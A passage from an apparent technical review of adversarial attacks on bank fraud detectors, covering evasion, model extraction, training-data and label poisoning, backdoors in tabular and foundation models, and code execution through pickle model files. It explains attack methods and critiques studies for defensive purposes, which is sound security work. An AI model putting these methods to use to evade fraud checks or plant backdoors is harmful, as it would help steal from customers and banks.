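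The simulated data is probably the better guide to how much hidden histories matter, because its features have known meanings. The real card data had been anonymised, and the researchers chose at random which features the attacker controlled.

Several simplifications limit how far these results apply to a live system. Half the payments in each dataset were frauds, and a bank where frauds are one payment in 500 can't use a model tuned for that. The program earns the same reward for stealing €5 as €5,000, so it may succeed by stealing small amounts. Each round uses a new card, so earlier thefts never appear in the card's history. The detector also stays fixed for all 4,000 frauds, while a bank would retrain a real one, partly on accepted frauds labeled "legitimate". Lunghi and colleagues add that the attack doesn't yet handle categories such as card type, or limits on how often a card can be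 used, and they don't regard it as an immediate threat to any real system.

### Does a fraud that fools one model fool another?

Surrogate attacks depend on *transfer*, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. Carminati and colleagues found little transfer with image methods, but Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a great deal in *Foe for Fraud*. They trained a logistic regression on a public set of 284,807 card payments from 2013, then changed each feature of the frauds it detected by 2.2 in the direction of the gradient. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. When they gave the 36 frauds that now evaded detection to a random forest trained on the same payments, 34 of them (94%) fooled it too.

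The two results don't really conflict. Fok and colleagues tested transfer only on frauds that had already fooled the first model, and they moved every feature a long way. In the example they print, one feature goes from −0.15 to −2.35. They also made changes that no fraudster could make. Only two of the 30 features in that example have a plain meaning: the amount, which the attack lowers from 19.73 to 17.53, and the time of payment, which it delays by 2.2 seconds. The other 28 are anonymised mixtures of the original fields, which a fraudster can't set directly. The results reported for the random forest are also inconsistent, since its recall is given as 0.95 but a table shows it catching all 96 frauds. The experiment therefore shows that two quite different algorithms trained on the same data can share weaknesses, but a thief at a checkout couldn't exploit them.

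Evasion also works against newer kinds of model. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used network traffic data to test XGBoost and large pretrained models that classify a new record by comparing it with labelled examples, and evasion succeeded against both types. As a control, the experiment included random changes of the same size as the deliberate ones. At the largest size, deliberate changes fooled XGBoost 65% of the time and random ones 26% of the time, so a fair part of the apparent success did not depend on choosing the changes carefully. As with the card data, many of the altered records may be ones an attacker could not actually send.

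### FraudBench and the problem of impossible records

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, made the problem of impossible records the subject of their experiment. They ran the same attack on the same models under different rules about what the attacker may change. Their four datasets differ in what makes a record valid:

| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Conditions for a valid record |
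|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (the 2013 card payments) | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, as the features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | One category per field; no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club (loans) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment matches amount, interest and term; some fields can't exceed others |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One category per field; amounts and locations within range |

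The Lending Club task is to predict which borrowers will default, which is a credit risk problem rather than payment fraud. Zeng and colleagues included it because its records have the richest internal rules, and because borrowers control some fields and the lender controls others.

They tested three model families on each dataset: a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack has full access to the neural network's parameters and changes each feature in ten steps by at most 0.1, which for a numerical feature is a tenth of its standard deviation. Four *protocols* define the rules:

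- Protocol A lets the attack change anything, whether or not the result is a valid record.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and then discards the invalid records.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step, so that the attack continues from something closer to a valid record.
- Protocol C2 adds a mask that freezes the fields a real attacker couldn't edit.

The next table shows the neural network's PR-AUC and the three-run average number of valid records whose classification changed. Zeng and colleagues used only A and B on CCFD because it has no validity rules to build in.

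| Dataset | Valid successes, A and B | C1 | C2 | PR-AUC with no attack | PR-AUC, A | PR-AUC, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.0 | – | – | 0.683 | 0.598 | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |

The jump from 3.7 to 2,832.3 on Lending Club comes from the formula for loan instalments. A loan of L at a monthly interest rate r over t months has a fixed instalment of L·r(1+r)^t / ((1+r)^t − 1). For 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, that is 332.14. An unrestricted attack might lower the loan to 9,800 and raise the instalment to 340, when the formula gives 325.50. Nearly every record it produces breaks the formula like this, so the filter in Protocol B removes nearly every successful attack. Protocol C1 recalculates the instalment after each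 step, so the attack produces valid records that fool the model just as well.

The other figures confirm that the formula never protected the model. PR-AUC is 0.105 under A, C1 and C2. Under C1, 73% of the changed classifications were valid, which implies about 2,830 changes in all, almost the same as under C2. The mask made the remaining quarter valid without reducing the attacker's successes, probably by freezing fields whose rules the repair step didn't cover. Changing the fields a borrower fills in, such as loan amount, income and purpose, was enough to mislead the model.

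On IEEE-CIS the mask had the opposite effect. Software stores a category such as card brand as a set of zeros and ones, and an unrestricted attack produces cards that are 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard. Restoring a single brand at each step raised the valid successes from zero to 93.7. But this model relies mostly on fields that the payment firm computes or holds, which a customer can't edit. Freezing those fields cut the successes to 4.3 and brought PR-AUC back to 0.412, close to its value with no attack. A model is therefore harder to evade when it relies on features outside the attacker's control, and Lunghi and colleagues are trying to train fraud detectors on that principle. Aggregated features are only partly outside the attacker's control, because a patient fraudster can change them by making payments in advance.

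Protocol B can badly mislead a bank that uses it to test its own model. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, no successful attack passed the filter, and the PR-AUC reported under B equals the PR-AUC with no attack. The bank could conclude that its model is robust when the test has shown only that the attack was too crude to pass the filter.

The choice of protocol changes which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues compared all three model families using Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network came first under protocol A and last under B, and XGBoost did the reverse. A bank shouldn't choose a model from either ranking, because the researchers didn't run Square Attack under C1 or C2. The study therefore has no realistic result for tree models, which many banks use. The choice of attack also matters. On CCFD, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack,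 but this fell to 0.002 in a partial check with another method, HopSkipJump.

The benchmark has other limits, most of which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. They used a tenth of each dataset and only three random seeds. They set aside a fifth of that tenth for testing, so CCFD's test set holds about ten frauds, which explains why its scores vary so much from run to run. They also treated the records as fixed rows, so an altered payment never affects the features of the next one.

 

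The budget of 0.1 is also not expressed in money, so an attack counts as equally successful whether it halves a thief's takings or leaves them untouched. Any changed classification counts as a success, which could include a sound loan that the attack pushed into the default class.

### Which defences helped

Zeng and colleagues also compared defences, using C2 on the three datasets with validity rules and A on CCFD. In *adversarial training*, the bank attacks its own model during training and adds the altered records, correctly labelled, to the training data. *Clipping* moves any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before the model processes it. The table gives PR-AUC under attack. The first three columns are for the neural network, and the ensemble is a different model included for comparison.

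| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with validity rules, and on Lending Club it fully reversed the damage. But the training and the test used the same attack at the same strength. A fraudster who shapes payments in some other way might have more success against the defence. The scores also don't show how the defence affects false alarms in normal operation.

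Clipping didn't help on any dataset. The attack moves a value by a tenth of a standard deviation, so an ordinary value stays far inside the clipping limit. Clipping also removes real information about extreme payments, which may be why the scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov got worse.

The ensemble did well only on CCFD, where the test set has so few frauds that every score is uncertain. Its failure on the other datasets fits the finding by Fok and colleagues that different models can share weaknesses. A payment that fools one model in a bank's ensemble may therefore also fool the others.

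### What scores and decline reasons reveal

An attacker who can't obtain bank data may be able to build a surrogate model from the detector's outputs. This is called *model theft*, or model extraction, and how easy it is depends on what the bank returns with each decision.

A bare refusal shows only that a payment scored above the threshold. An exact score reveals far more. In a logistic regression with 20 features, the score p satisfies

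log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

where the x values are the features and b and the w values are the model's 21 parameters. Each scored payment with known features gives one equation, so 21 suitable payments are enough to solve for the whole model. Tree models and neural networks don't yield to such simple algebra, but scores still help an attacker to copy them. The hidden history features offer some protection here too, because without them the attacker can't write down the equations.

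In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker can copy models of this general kind with few queries. They attacked five types of model on six public datasets, none of them about fraud, using 100 queries on the smallest dataset and 1,000 on the others. The attacker knew the type of model, received its probabilities and held a separate tenth of each dataset. The attack starts with queries based on a few of those records, spreads its queries widely and then searches for the points where the model's answer changes. On average, the copies agreed with the originals on 80.1% of new records.

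That figure needs care in fraud detection, where high agreement is easy to reach. The illustrative bank flags 0.68% of transfers, so a "copy" that accepted everything would agree with its detector 99.3% of the time and be useless to a thief. A thief needs the copy to agree with the detector on payments near the threshold, and the average doesn't measure that. Querying the detector is also difficult for a fraudster, who would have to make up to a thousand payments. A merchant sees many decisions but can't choose which payments customers make.

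Magara and colleagues also asked whether explanations make theft easier. Some services return the features that most influenced a decision, but using this ranking to choose the next query gave no consistent advantage. One common explanation tool also returns numerical ranges for each feature, and these improved some copies by up to 41 percentage points. But the ranges describe how the data is distributed, and an attacker with a tenth of the dataset could produce estimates that worked about as well. Estimates from only a few records kept most of the benefit, so withholding the ranges offered little protection.

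Explanations of what would have changed the decision are more dangerous. If a bank refuses a €500 transfer and says it would have accepted €400, that one answer reveals a point on the model's decision boundary. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows that an attacker can use such answers to reconstruct decision trees and random forests exactly. The attacker asks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, divides the space of possible inputs at that point, and repeats the question in each part until no part contains a reversal.

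The method needs a service that always finds the smallest change and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region. Magara and colleagues say deployed services rarely offer this. The number of queries can also grow very fast with the number of features. Khouna and colleagues copied decision trees trained on several datasets, including one on credit-card default, but their random forest experiments used a dataset with only five features.

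A bank should give customers the decision and a general reason, and keep exact scores and specific limits for its investigators. Transparency rules may sometimes require it to disclose more, and a payment firm that sells risk scores to merchants can't withhold them altogether. The firm could return a few broad bands instead of an exact number, which would make the algebra above unworkable but wouldn't stop an attacker from training a copy of the model on its decisions.

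Even a close copy of the bank's detector may mislead the thief about which frauds will get through. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) found in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* that many different copies can agree with the target equally well and still differ considerably in other respects. Two copies that match the detector on ordinary payments could disagree about a carefully shaped fraud, and the thief would have to submit it to find out which was right.

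## Poisoning: corrupting what the detector learns

Poisoning corrupts the training data or labels, which causes the next model to make new mistakes, whereas evasion exploits mistakes that a model already makes. Because the illustrative bank retrains every week, a corrupted record can influence each new model until someone removes the record or it becomes too old to carry much weight.

How much an attacker can corrupt depends mainly on access. An attacker who can only submit payments adds to the training data one payment at a time and can't choose the labels. With write access to the data or the labels, an attacker can change thousands of records at once, including records of payments they had no part in. Most of the dramatic results in research assume write access.

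### How one accepted fraud does damage twice

Suppose a thief takes over a customer's account and sends €480 to his own account. The detector scores the transfer 0.74, below the bank's threshold of 0.80, so the thief evades detection and the bank releases the payment. If the customer doesn't dispute it within a month, the bank labels it legitimate by default and trains the next model on it, which poisons the training data.

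The payment also has an effect before the model is retrained, because it enters the customer's payment history at once. When the thief sends a second €480, the 30-day sum for that recipient is €480 instead of zero and the recipient is no longer new, so the second theft may score lower. Paladini and colleagues leave known frauds out of the history when they compute such features, but a bank can't leave out frauds it doesn't know about.

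### An attack on thirty customers

Paladini and colleagues built an attack based on this principle and simulated it against their six detectors. As in the evasion attack by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker drafts frauds to suit each victim's history and screens them with a surrogate model trained on the same bank's older transfers. When the surrogate rejects a draft, as it did about nine times in ten, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, giving up once the sum is too small to be worth stealing.

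The attacker then submits the remaining payments. If the detector flags one, the bank puts the account on hold and the attacker loses that victim. If the detector accepts it, the payment enters the training data as legitimate. The attacker waits for the next retraining, then submits more and larger payments. A "conservative" attacker plans to raise the amounts by 75% each round, a "medium" one by somewhat more, and a "greedy" one by 175%.

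The experiment used about 471,000 real, legitimate transfers made between October 2014 and February 2015. The researchers added about 4,800 frauds, of which at most 627 were real, and generated the others with a procedure that banking experts had validated. Each simulated attack lasted two months and targeted 30 customers chosen at random. The researchers ran every combination of detector, plan, attacker knowledge and retraining schedule three times and averaged the results.

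The table shows the results for the black-box attacker, averaged over the three plans, with retraining every two weeks. The last two columns show the effect of a defence described below. A victim counts as protected once the detector has flagged one of the thief's payments, even if earlier ones went through.

| Detector | Stolen | Victims protected | Stolen, with defence | Victims protected, with defence |
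|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €52,800 | 85% | €49,500 | 87% |
| Random forest | €54,700 | 89% | €3,800 | 99% |
| XGBoost | €186,700 | 71% | €1,300 | 99% |
| Logistic regression | €256,500 | 63% | €63,000 | 90% |
| Neural network | €266,800 | 59% | €113,900 | 81% |
| Support vector machine | €290,800 | 61% | €25,000 | 97% |

(A support vector machine separates frauds from legitimate payments by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.)

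The choice of detector mattered more than the attacker's knowledge, unless that knowledge was complete. An attacker who also knew the features and the retraining schedule gained no consistent advantage. Across these two cases, the detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of victims, but average thefts still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, or between €1,400 and €12,900 for each of the 30 customers. Protection often came late. For instance, when the conservative attacker faced the random forest, the detector protected 89% of the victims, but the median flagged payment came 16 days into the attack. An attacker with complete knowledge was never caught and stole between €213,000 and €1.03 million.

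The simulation probably overstates all these losses because it assumes that only the detector can protect a victim. A real customer who lost €12,900 in two months might well notice and complain, which would stop the theft and correct the labels. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting a bank's losses.

*AdvBench*, a master's thesis by Biarese from the same research group in Milan, tested other ways of generating frauds. It adapted four gradient methods, most of them from image recognition, and ran them against five kinds of detector that retrained every two weeks. Attackers using these methods stole far less than those using methods that need only the surrogate's output, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector. Biarese attributes the difference to the less precise surrogates used with the gradient methods. A bank that tested itself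 only with standard gradient attacks could therefore underestimate its exposure.

### Training the detector on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues propose a defence that adapts adversarial training to payments. Before each retraining, the bank takes random legitimate transfers and turns them into frauds of the kind a careful thief would submit. It keeps the customer, amount and time, because a thief can imitate those, and changes the recipient and the connection, which a thief usually can't match. In their example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same amount, at the same second, to a Spanish account through a different internet provider.

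The bank then computes the aggregated features for these artificial frauds and scores them with a provisional model. It discards any that the model already catches. It labels the rest "fraud", puts them in the training data in place of the original transfers, and trains the final model on the result. Depending on the detector, artificial frauds made up between 10% and 50% of the fraud examples.

Against attackers with limited knowledge, the defence cut thefts by at least 45% in every setting for five of the six detectors. It almost completely stopped the attack on XGBoost. Even an attacker who knew everything, including the defence, stole between 18% and 84% less. This attacker still went undetected but found fewer payments that would get through.

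False positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. The illustrative bank raises 4,990 false alarms a month, so it would have between about 670 and 4,130 more. At five minutes each, reviewing 4,130 more alarms would take about 340 hours a month, or about two more investigators. The researchers had ruled out any setting that more than doubled false positives, so a bank that wanted more protection would have to accept a larger increase.

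The exception was the active-learning detector, whose customers suffered 31.89% more thefts in one setting with the defence in place. The paper's introduction lists this figure as the smallest saving, but the results table shows an increase. With weekly retraining, the increase reached 39% in one case.

These increases may be due to chance. The researchers also tested two ways of filtering outliers from the training data. They expected both to fail because the frauds imitate ordinary payments. Under attackers with limited knowledge, the change in average thefts ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise, with no consistent pattern. The researchers attribute this variation to which 30 customers the attacker happened to pick. If the choice of victims can change the results that much, the experiment can't show whether the defence helps or harms the active-learning detector. The savings of more than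 90% with the random forest and XGBoost are much too large to explain this way.

The defence works mainly by catching the first attempt. If the first fraud against a customer went through, that customer remained exposed, and thefts from such customers sometimes grew faster than before. For the support vector machine in one setting, total thefts fell by 68% but the weekly growth rate tripled. Paladini and colleagues conclude that the first accepted fraud had already poisoned the model. Their experiment can't establish that, which matters because other researchers doubt that an outsider can poison a fraud detector at all.

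### Can outsiders submit enough payments to matter?

Lunghi and colleagues raise this doubt because a production system processes so many payments. The numbers in the Italian experiment are indeed small. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the frauds that got through made up between 0.011% and 0.024% of all transfers, or 55 to 114 payments per attack in a dataset of 476,000.

However, a model's score for a payment can depend mostly on a small part of the training data. A decision tree, for example, sorts payments into groups and scores each group by its share of frauds. Suppose one group in the illustrative bank's training data holds 100 transfers, 85 of them frauds. New payments in that group score about 0.85, and the bank stops them. Adding ten frauds labelled "legitimate" lowers the score to 85/110, or about 0.77, which is below the threshold. Those ten payments are 0.001% of the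 month's transfers. An attack on a narrow group can therefore succeed with far fewer payments than one that aims to make the whole model worse.

But a fraudster can't simply submit those ten payments, because the bank stops payments in that group. The fraudster has to start with payments that the detector accepts and hope that the retrained model will also accept slightly larger ones. An insider who can edit labels doesn't have this problem.

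The gradual increase in the Italian attack was meant to exploit this, and the thefts did grow, on average by between 21% and 128% a week. At least three explanations would fit that growth without any change in the model:

- The attacker had planned to take more each round, whether or not the detector became more tolerant.
- Accepted frauds became part of the victims' payment histories, which made later ones look more familiar.
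- The victims who remained after the first round were those whose fraudulent payments the detector found hardest to recognise.

The researchers didn't run the same attack against a detector that was never retrained, so they couldn't separate these effects from poisoning. Their comparison of retraining schedules provides only weak evidence. If accepted frauds strongly corrupted the model, weekly and two-weekly retraining should probably have produced different losses, but generally they didn't. The one clear exception was a neural network facing an attacker with complete knowledge, who stole between €729,000 and €914,000 under weekly retraining but at most €555,000 under two-weekly retraining.

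An experiment in a much simpler setting suggests that small doses can accumulate. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment by Zhan and others in which an attacker added a few malicious examples before each update of a model. The share of wrong answers was 0% after the first round, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% after the fifteenth. A bank that watched only for sudden drops in accuracy would have seen almost nothing for ten rounds. But the data was synthetic and had only two dimensions. The survey's suggestion that the method would carry over to credit and fraud models is a conjecture.

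Lunghi and colleagues are probably right that fraudsters can't noticeably degrade a large detector by submitting payments. But their argument about volume doesn't apply to attacks on a few victims, which don't need to change the model for anyone else. Nobody has yet shown, though, that these attacks are profitable because the model learns from them. Repeated evasion would cost the bank the same money. This matters because removing the frauds from the training data would help against poisoning, but not if the model would have accepted them anyway.

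### Flipped labels

Anyone who can write to the bank's data has more direct methods. The survey by Zeng and colleagues divides the poisoning of financial data into three types: changing the labels but not the payments, changing the features but not the labels, and inserting new records. At the illustrative bank, these correspond to editing investigators' verdicts, editing the feature store and adding rows to the training table.

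In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on a million insurance claims. Flipping 5% of the labels cut the model's recall from 88% to 47% and its precision from 79% to 38%. The share of honest claims it wrongly flagged as fraud rose from 0.5% to 2.8%.

No single set of test claims could produce all of these results. A model that catches 88% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest claims would have the reported accuracy of 97.2% only if about 20% of claims were fraudulent. The poisoned model's reported accuracy of 74.5% would require about 45%, and the precision figures would require between 2% and 4%.

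It is also unclear which labels the researchers flipped. They write in one place that they flipped 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another only that they flipped 5% of fraud labels. The difference is large when frauds are rare. Suppose the illustrative bank knew the true label of every transfer in a month. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels would make 100 of its 2,000 frauds look legitimate. Flipping 5% of all labels would also make 49,900 legitimate transfers look like frauds. Of the 51,800 transfers then labelled as fraud, only 1,900, or fewer than 4%, would be real frauds.

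The attack could plausibly ruin a detector under the second reading, but probably not under the first. Default labels already leave up to 200 missed frauds a month mislabeled in normal operation. If 100 wrong labels were enough to halve recall, a detector trained on default labels would hardly work even without an attack.

The test may also be flawed. Kure and colleagues describe a workflow that simulates the poisoning before splitting the data into training and test sets. If they did so, the test set also contained flipped labels, and even a perfect model would have appeared to make mistakes. Poisoning plausibly made the model worse, since wrong labels do harm a model, but the fall from 88% to 47% isn't a sound estimate of how much damage 5% poisoning would do.

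A thief with access to labels would have little reason to flip them at random. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Gallagher and others on forecasts of stock and futures prices, which flipped the buy and sell labels of the least profitable 10% of examples and increased losses by more than 130%. In fraud detection, the obvious targets are an accomplice's payments. An investigator who marks such a payment as legitimate releases the money at once and also adds a false example to the next model's training data. Only the release is certain, so for many dishonest investigators the poisoning would be a by-product of the theft.

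An attacker who wants to make the detector useless can flip labels at random. Relabeling thousands of honest payments as fraud would fill the review queue with false alarms, but a simple count of fraud labels would reveal the change. The illustrative bank's monthly count would rise from about 2,000 to more than 50,000. A mistaken option in the training command could mislabel data on the same scale by accident.

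### Backdoors in models trained on tables

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still works on ordinary payments. The attacker puts a pattern, called the *trigger*, into some of the training records along with the label the attacker wants, and the model learns to connect the two. Measures such as recall and precision don't reveal the backdoor because the test payments don't contain the trigger.

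*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested backdoors on tables like those banks use. Earlier attacks mostly altered only numerical columns. CatBack converts each category, such as an occupation, into a number based on how often it occurs, so one calculation can adjust every column. It searches for a single set of changes that pushes records towards the attacker's label while keeping them close to the most common values in the data. The attacker applies these changes to a small share of the records, converts the numbers back into categories and returns the table to the victim, who trains a model on it as usual.

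The attack was tested on five datasets and four types of model (XGBoost and three neural networks). With 1% of the training records poisoned, the models in most cases gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 90% of records containing the trigger. Accuracy on clean records hardly changed. The attack also worked on Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning platform, where poisoning 2% of the records gave success rates between 97% and 100% and the platform issued no warning.

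One of the datasets contained the 2013 card payments that the evasion studies also used. The results on this dataset are less worrying for a bank than they look, because Tajalli and colleagues chose 1, the label for fraud, as the trigger's target in most of their tests. The trigger made legitimate payments look fraudulent with success rates of nearly 100%. That could harass customers or overload investigators, but a thief wants fraudulent payments to look legitimate.

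They also tested the label "legitimate" and reported success rates of about 99.9%. But 99.8% of the payments in the dataset are legitimate. If the test added the trigger to both legitimate and fraudulent payments, a model that ignored the trigger would have scored almost as high. To show that a backdoor helps a thief, the researchers would have to report how many frauds the model missed with the trigger and how many it missed without it.

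The poison would also outnumber the frauds, since 1% of the card data is about 2,850 payments, nearly six times the number of frauds in the whole dataset. If an attacker labelled them all "fraud", a simple count would expose the attack, but they would be hard to notice among the other payments if they were labelled "legitimate". At the illustrative bank, 1% of a month's transfers is 10,000, which is too many for a fraudster to submit as payments but feasible for someone who can edit the training table.

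The attacker wouldn't need such a sophisticated trigger, because a much cruder method, which sets a few features to fixed values, worked just as well on the card data. But a thief does need a trigger that a real payment can carry. Nobody could set most of the card dataset's anonymised features at a checkout, so these experiments don't show that a usable trigger exists. In a bank's own data, a trigger would have to consist of fields such as the amount and time, or of a history that the thief builds up through earlier payments.

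### Finding the poisoned records

A bank could try to find poisoned records with an outlier detector, which flags records that look unusual. Tajalli and colleagues tested two common detectors on a census dataset and a dataset on forest vegetation, after poisoning 2% of the records. *Isolation Forest* splits the data at random and flags records that are quickly separated from the rest. *DBSCAN* groups records that lie close together and flags those that belong to no group. The table gives the results for both datasets.

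| Method and dataset | Clean records flagged | Poisoned records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest, census | 520 of 25,528 (2%) | 0 of 520 |
| Isolation Forest, forest | 9,296 of 455,513 (2%) | 0 of 9,296 |
| DBSCAN, census | 14,204 of 25,528 (56%) | 94 of 520 (18%) |
| DBSCAN, forest | 63,079 of 455,513 (14%) | 2,123 of 9,296 (23%) |

Isolation Forest flagged 520 census records and caught none of the poisoned ones, whereas flagging the same number at random would have caught about ten. This is probably because CatBack moves records towards the most common values, so they look more typical than the average honest record. DBSCAN flagged so many clean records that its output would be useless to an investigator. Results were similar on the other datasets. Paladini and colleagues found much the same when they filtered training data for frauds that imitate ordinary payments.

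Defences that examine the model did somewhat better, though not reliably. *Fine-pruning* removes part of a neural network and trains the rest a little longer. On the card data, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.15% for one network but only to 91% for another. It can't be used on tree models, which have no neurons to remove.

Retraining on changed data also weakened the backdoor in some cases. In a test that involved altering a quarter of the columns and then retraining, the attack's success rate on the census data fell to 19% for one network but stayed at 99% for another. A bank that retrains weekly can't rely on this effect, because the poisoned records may stay in its training data for months. The surest remedy is to trace who added or changed the poisoned records and remove those records, which the bank can do only if it has kept that information.

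### Models that read labelled examples when they predict

In the attacks described so far, a poisoned record has no effect until the next training run. *Tabular foundation models*, pretrained models that classify a record by comparing it with labelled examples, remove that delay. For each new payment, the bank gives the model a table of these examples, called the *context*, and doesn't fit any parameters of its own. Anyone who can edit the context can therefore change the next prediction.

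*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* measured this risk for two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The models classified network traffic as benign or malicious using a context of 2,000 examples. The attacker put a trigger into some of the examples and labelled them benign. With ten poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the context, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of malicious traffic carrying the trigger as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. On a second dataset, the rates were 100% and 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99%, even when the attacker poisoned a fifth of the context.

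In these tests, attacks without a trigger did much less damage than a few falsely labelled examples that shared one. Relabelling malicious examples as benign left accuracy above 99% when the attacker changed 10% of the context. At 20%, accuracy fell to 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL. Another attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled examples went into the context. Filling up to a fifth of the context with examples that closely resembled the opposite class had no systematic effect.

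The backdoor didn't affect XGBoost only because the researchers trained it on clean data as a control, so the comparison doesn't suggest that XGBoost is safer. CatBack planted backdoors in XGBoost with success rates as high as those for neural networks.

Ten poisoned rows can be enough, so a bank has good reason to protect a context table as carefully as its training data. But the experiment doesn't show that ten would be enough in a fraud detector. Half the examples in the context were malicious, and both models were already more than 99% accurate on this traffic, whereas frauds are rare and much harder to distinguish from honest payments. The trigger was also conspicuous. In its fixed form, it set the chosen features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check would find.

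The result is even weaker evidence of what a fraudster could do from outside. A random sample of 2,000 transfers from the illustrative bank would contain about four frauds, so the bank would have to choose its context deliberately, for instance by taking 1,000 known frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments. If it drew the legitimate ones at random from a month's transfers, each accepted fraud would have about one chance in a thousand of being included. To get ten into the context, a fraudster would need about 10,000 accepted payments, fifty times the number of frauds the detector misses in a month. An insider who can edit the table would need to change only ten rows, and the change would take effect with the next payment the bank scores.

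## Model files and software packages that run code when loaded

A malicious model file can do more harm than a poisoned model, which gives wrong scores, because loading the file may run a program that the attacker wrote. That program has the same permissions as the process that loads the file, so it may be able to read customers' payment histories, copy passwords or alter other software.

### How loading a file can run code

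Every week, the illustrative bank's training job saves a *model artifact*, the file or set of files from which another program loads the trained model. Loading involves *deserialization*, rebuilding a program object from a stored file. Python's standard format for this, *pickle*, can store almost any object because the file contains instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call functions. Pickle doesn't restrict which functions they call, so loading a model file can also start another program.

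Loading a model file that can run code crosses a *trust boundary*, a point where input from a less trusted party reaches a process with greater powers. Suppose a data scientist is allowed to save models but has no access to live payments. Code that the data scientist hid in a pickle file would run inside the scoring service, which has access to every payment. It could immediately change the score of any transfer without altering the training data. The file could also contain a working model, so tests of recall and precision would not detect the hidden code.

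### What each format stores and can run

The table compares the formats a fraud team is most likely to use. It is based on the official documentation for scikit-learn (*Model persistence*), XGBoost (*Introduction to Model IO*) and skops, and on a comparison in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). Scikit-learn is a widely used Python library for machine learning, and joblib is a variant of pickle that handles large models more efficiently.

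| Format | What it stores | What loading can run | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickle, joblib | The whole Python object | Any code | Custom functions from outside an installed package |
| XGBoost JSON | Trees, some parameters, the training objective | No stored code | Custom objectives, most training settings |
| XGBoost pickle | The same, plus training settings and custom functions | Any code | Models from other XGBoost versions, reliably |
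| skops | A description of the scikit-learn object | Types and functions on a trusted list | Custom functions |
| ONNX | A graph of standard mathematical operations | Those operations | The original Python object, many third-party models |
| Keras | A neural network's structure, weights and training settings | Custom code, if "safe mode" is off | Custom components that the loading program doesn't already have |

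For a fraud model built with XGBoost, JSON is usually the best format. Pickle also keeps the training settings, but XGBoost can export those as separate JSON. If the model uses a custom objective, such as one that counts a missed fraud as a hundred false alarms, the bank's own code has to supply that function when it loads the model. This is slightly inconvenient, but it lets colleagues review the function like any other code. XGBoost's developers still advise loading only JSON files that XGBoost produced, because others may crash the program.

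The choice is harder for the many scikit-learn models that come with preparatory steps, such as turning a recipient's country into numbers. Scikit-learn calls ONNX the most secure option but recommends running even ONNX models in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from the rest of the system. Before version 1.21.0, flaws in ONNX's loader let a malicious model use links to make the software read files outside the model's directory, according to *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) and *CVE-2026-34446* (2026), two entries in OSV's public vulnerability database.

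Converting an old pickle file to a safer format can run malicious code hidden in the file. The conversion command in skops loads the pickle, which runs any such code, before it creates the new file.

### Six flaws in "safe" loading

Digregorio and colleagues examined five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five *model hubs*, websites where people share trained models. They then studied the source code of Keras and skops, both of which advertised a safe way to load complete models. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let attackers run their own code through a model file.

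Three were in Keras, whose safe mode is on by default and should block custom code:

- Keras hardly checked the names of the components listed in a model file, so a file could name a general-purpose Python function instead of a layer of the network.
- After Keras's developers restricted those names to trusted modules, a file could still misuse Keras's own functions, including one that switches safe mode off.
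- Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for files in its older HDF5 format and gave no warning.

The other three were in skops, which asks the user to approve any type it doesn't already trust. In two of them, the approval check and the loader used different parts of the file, so a user could approve a harmless name while skops loaded something else. In the third, a function for documenting models switched to joblib if the file wasn't in the skops format.

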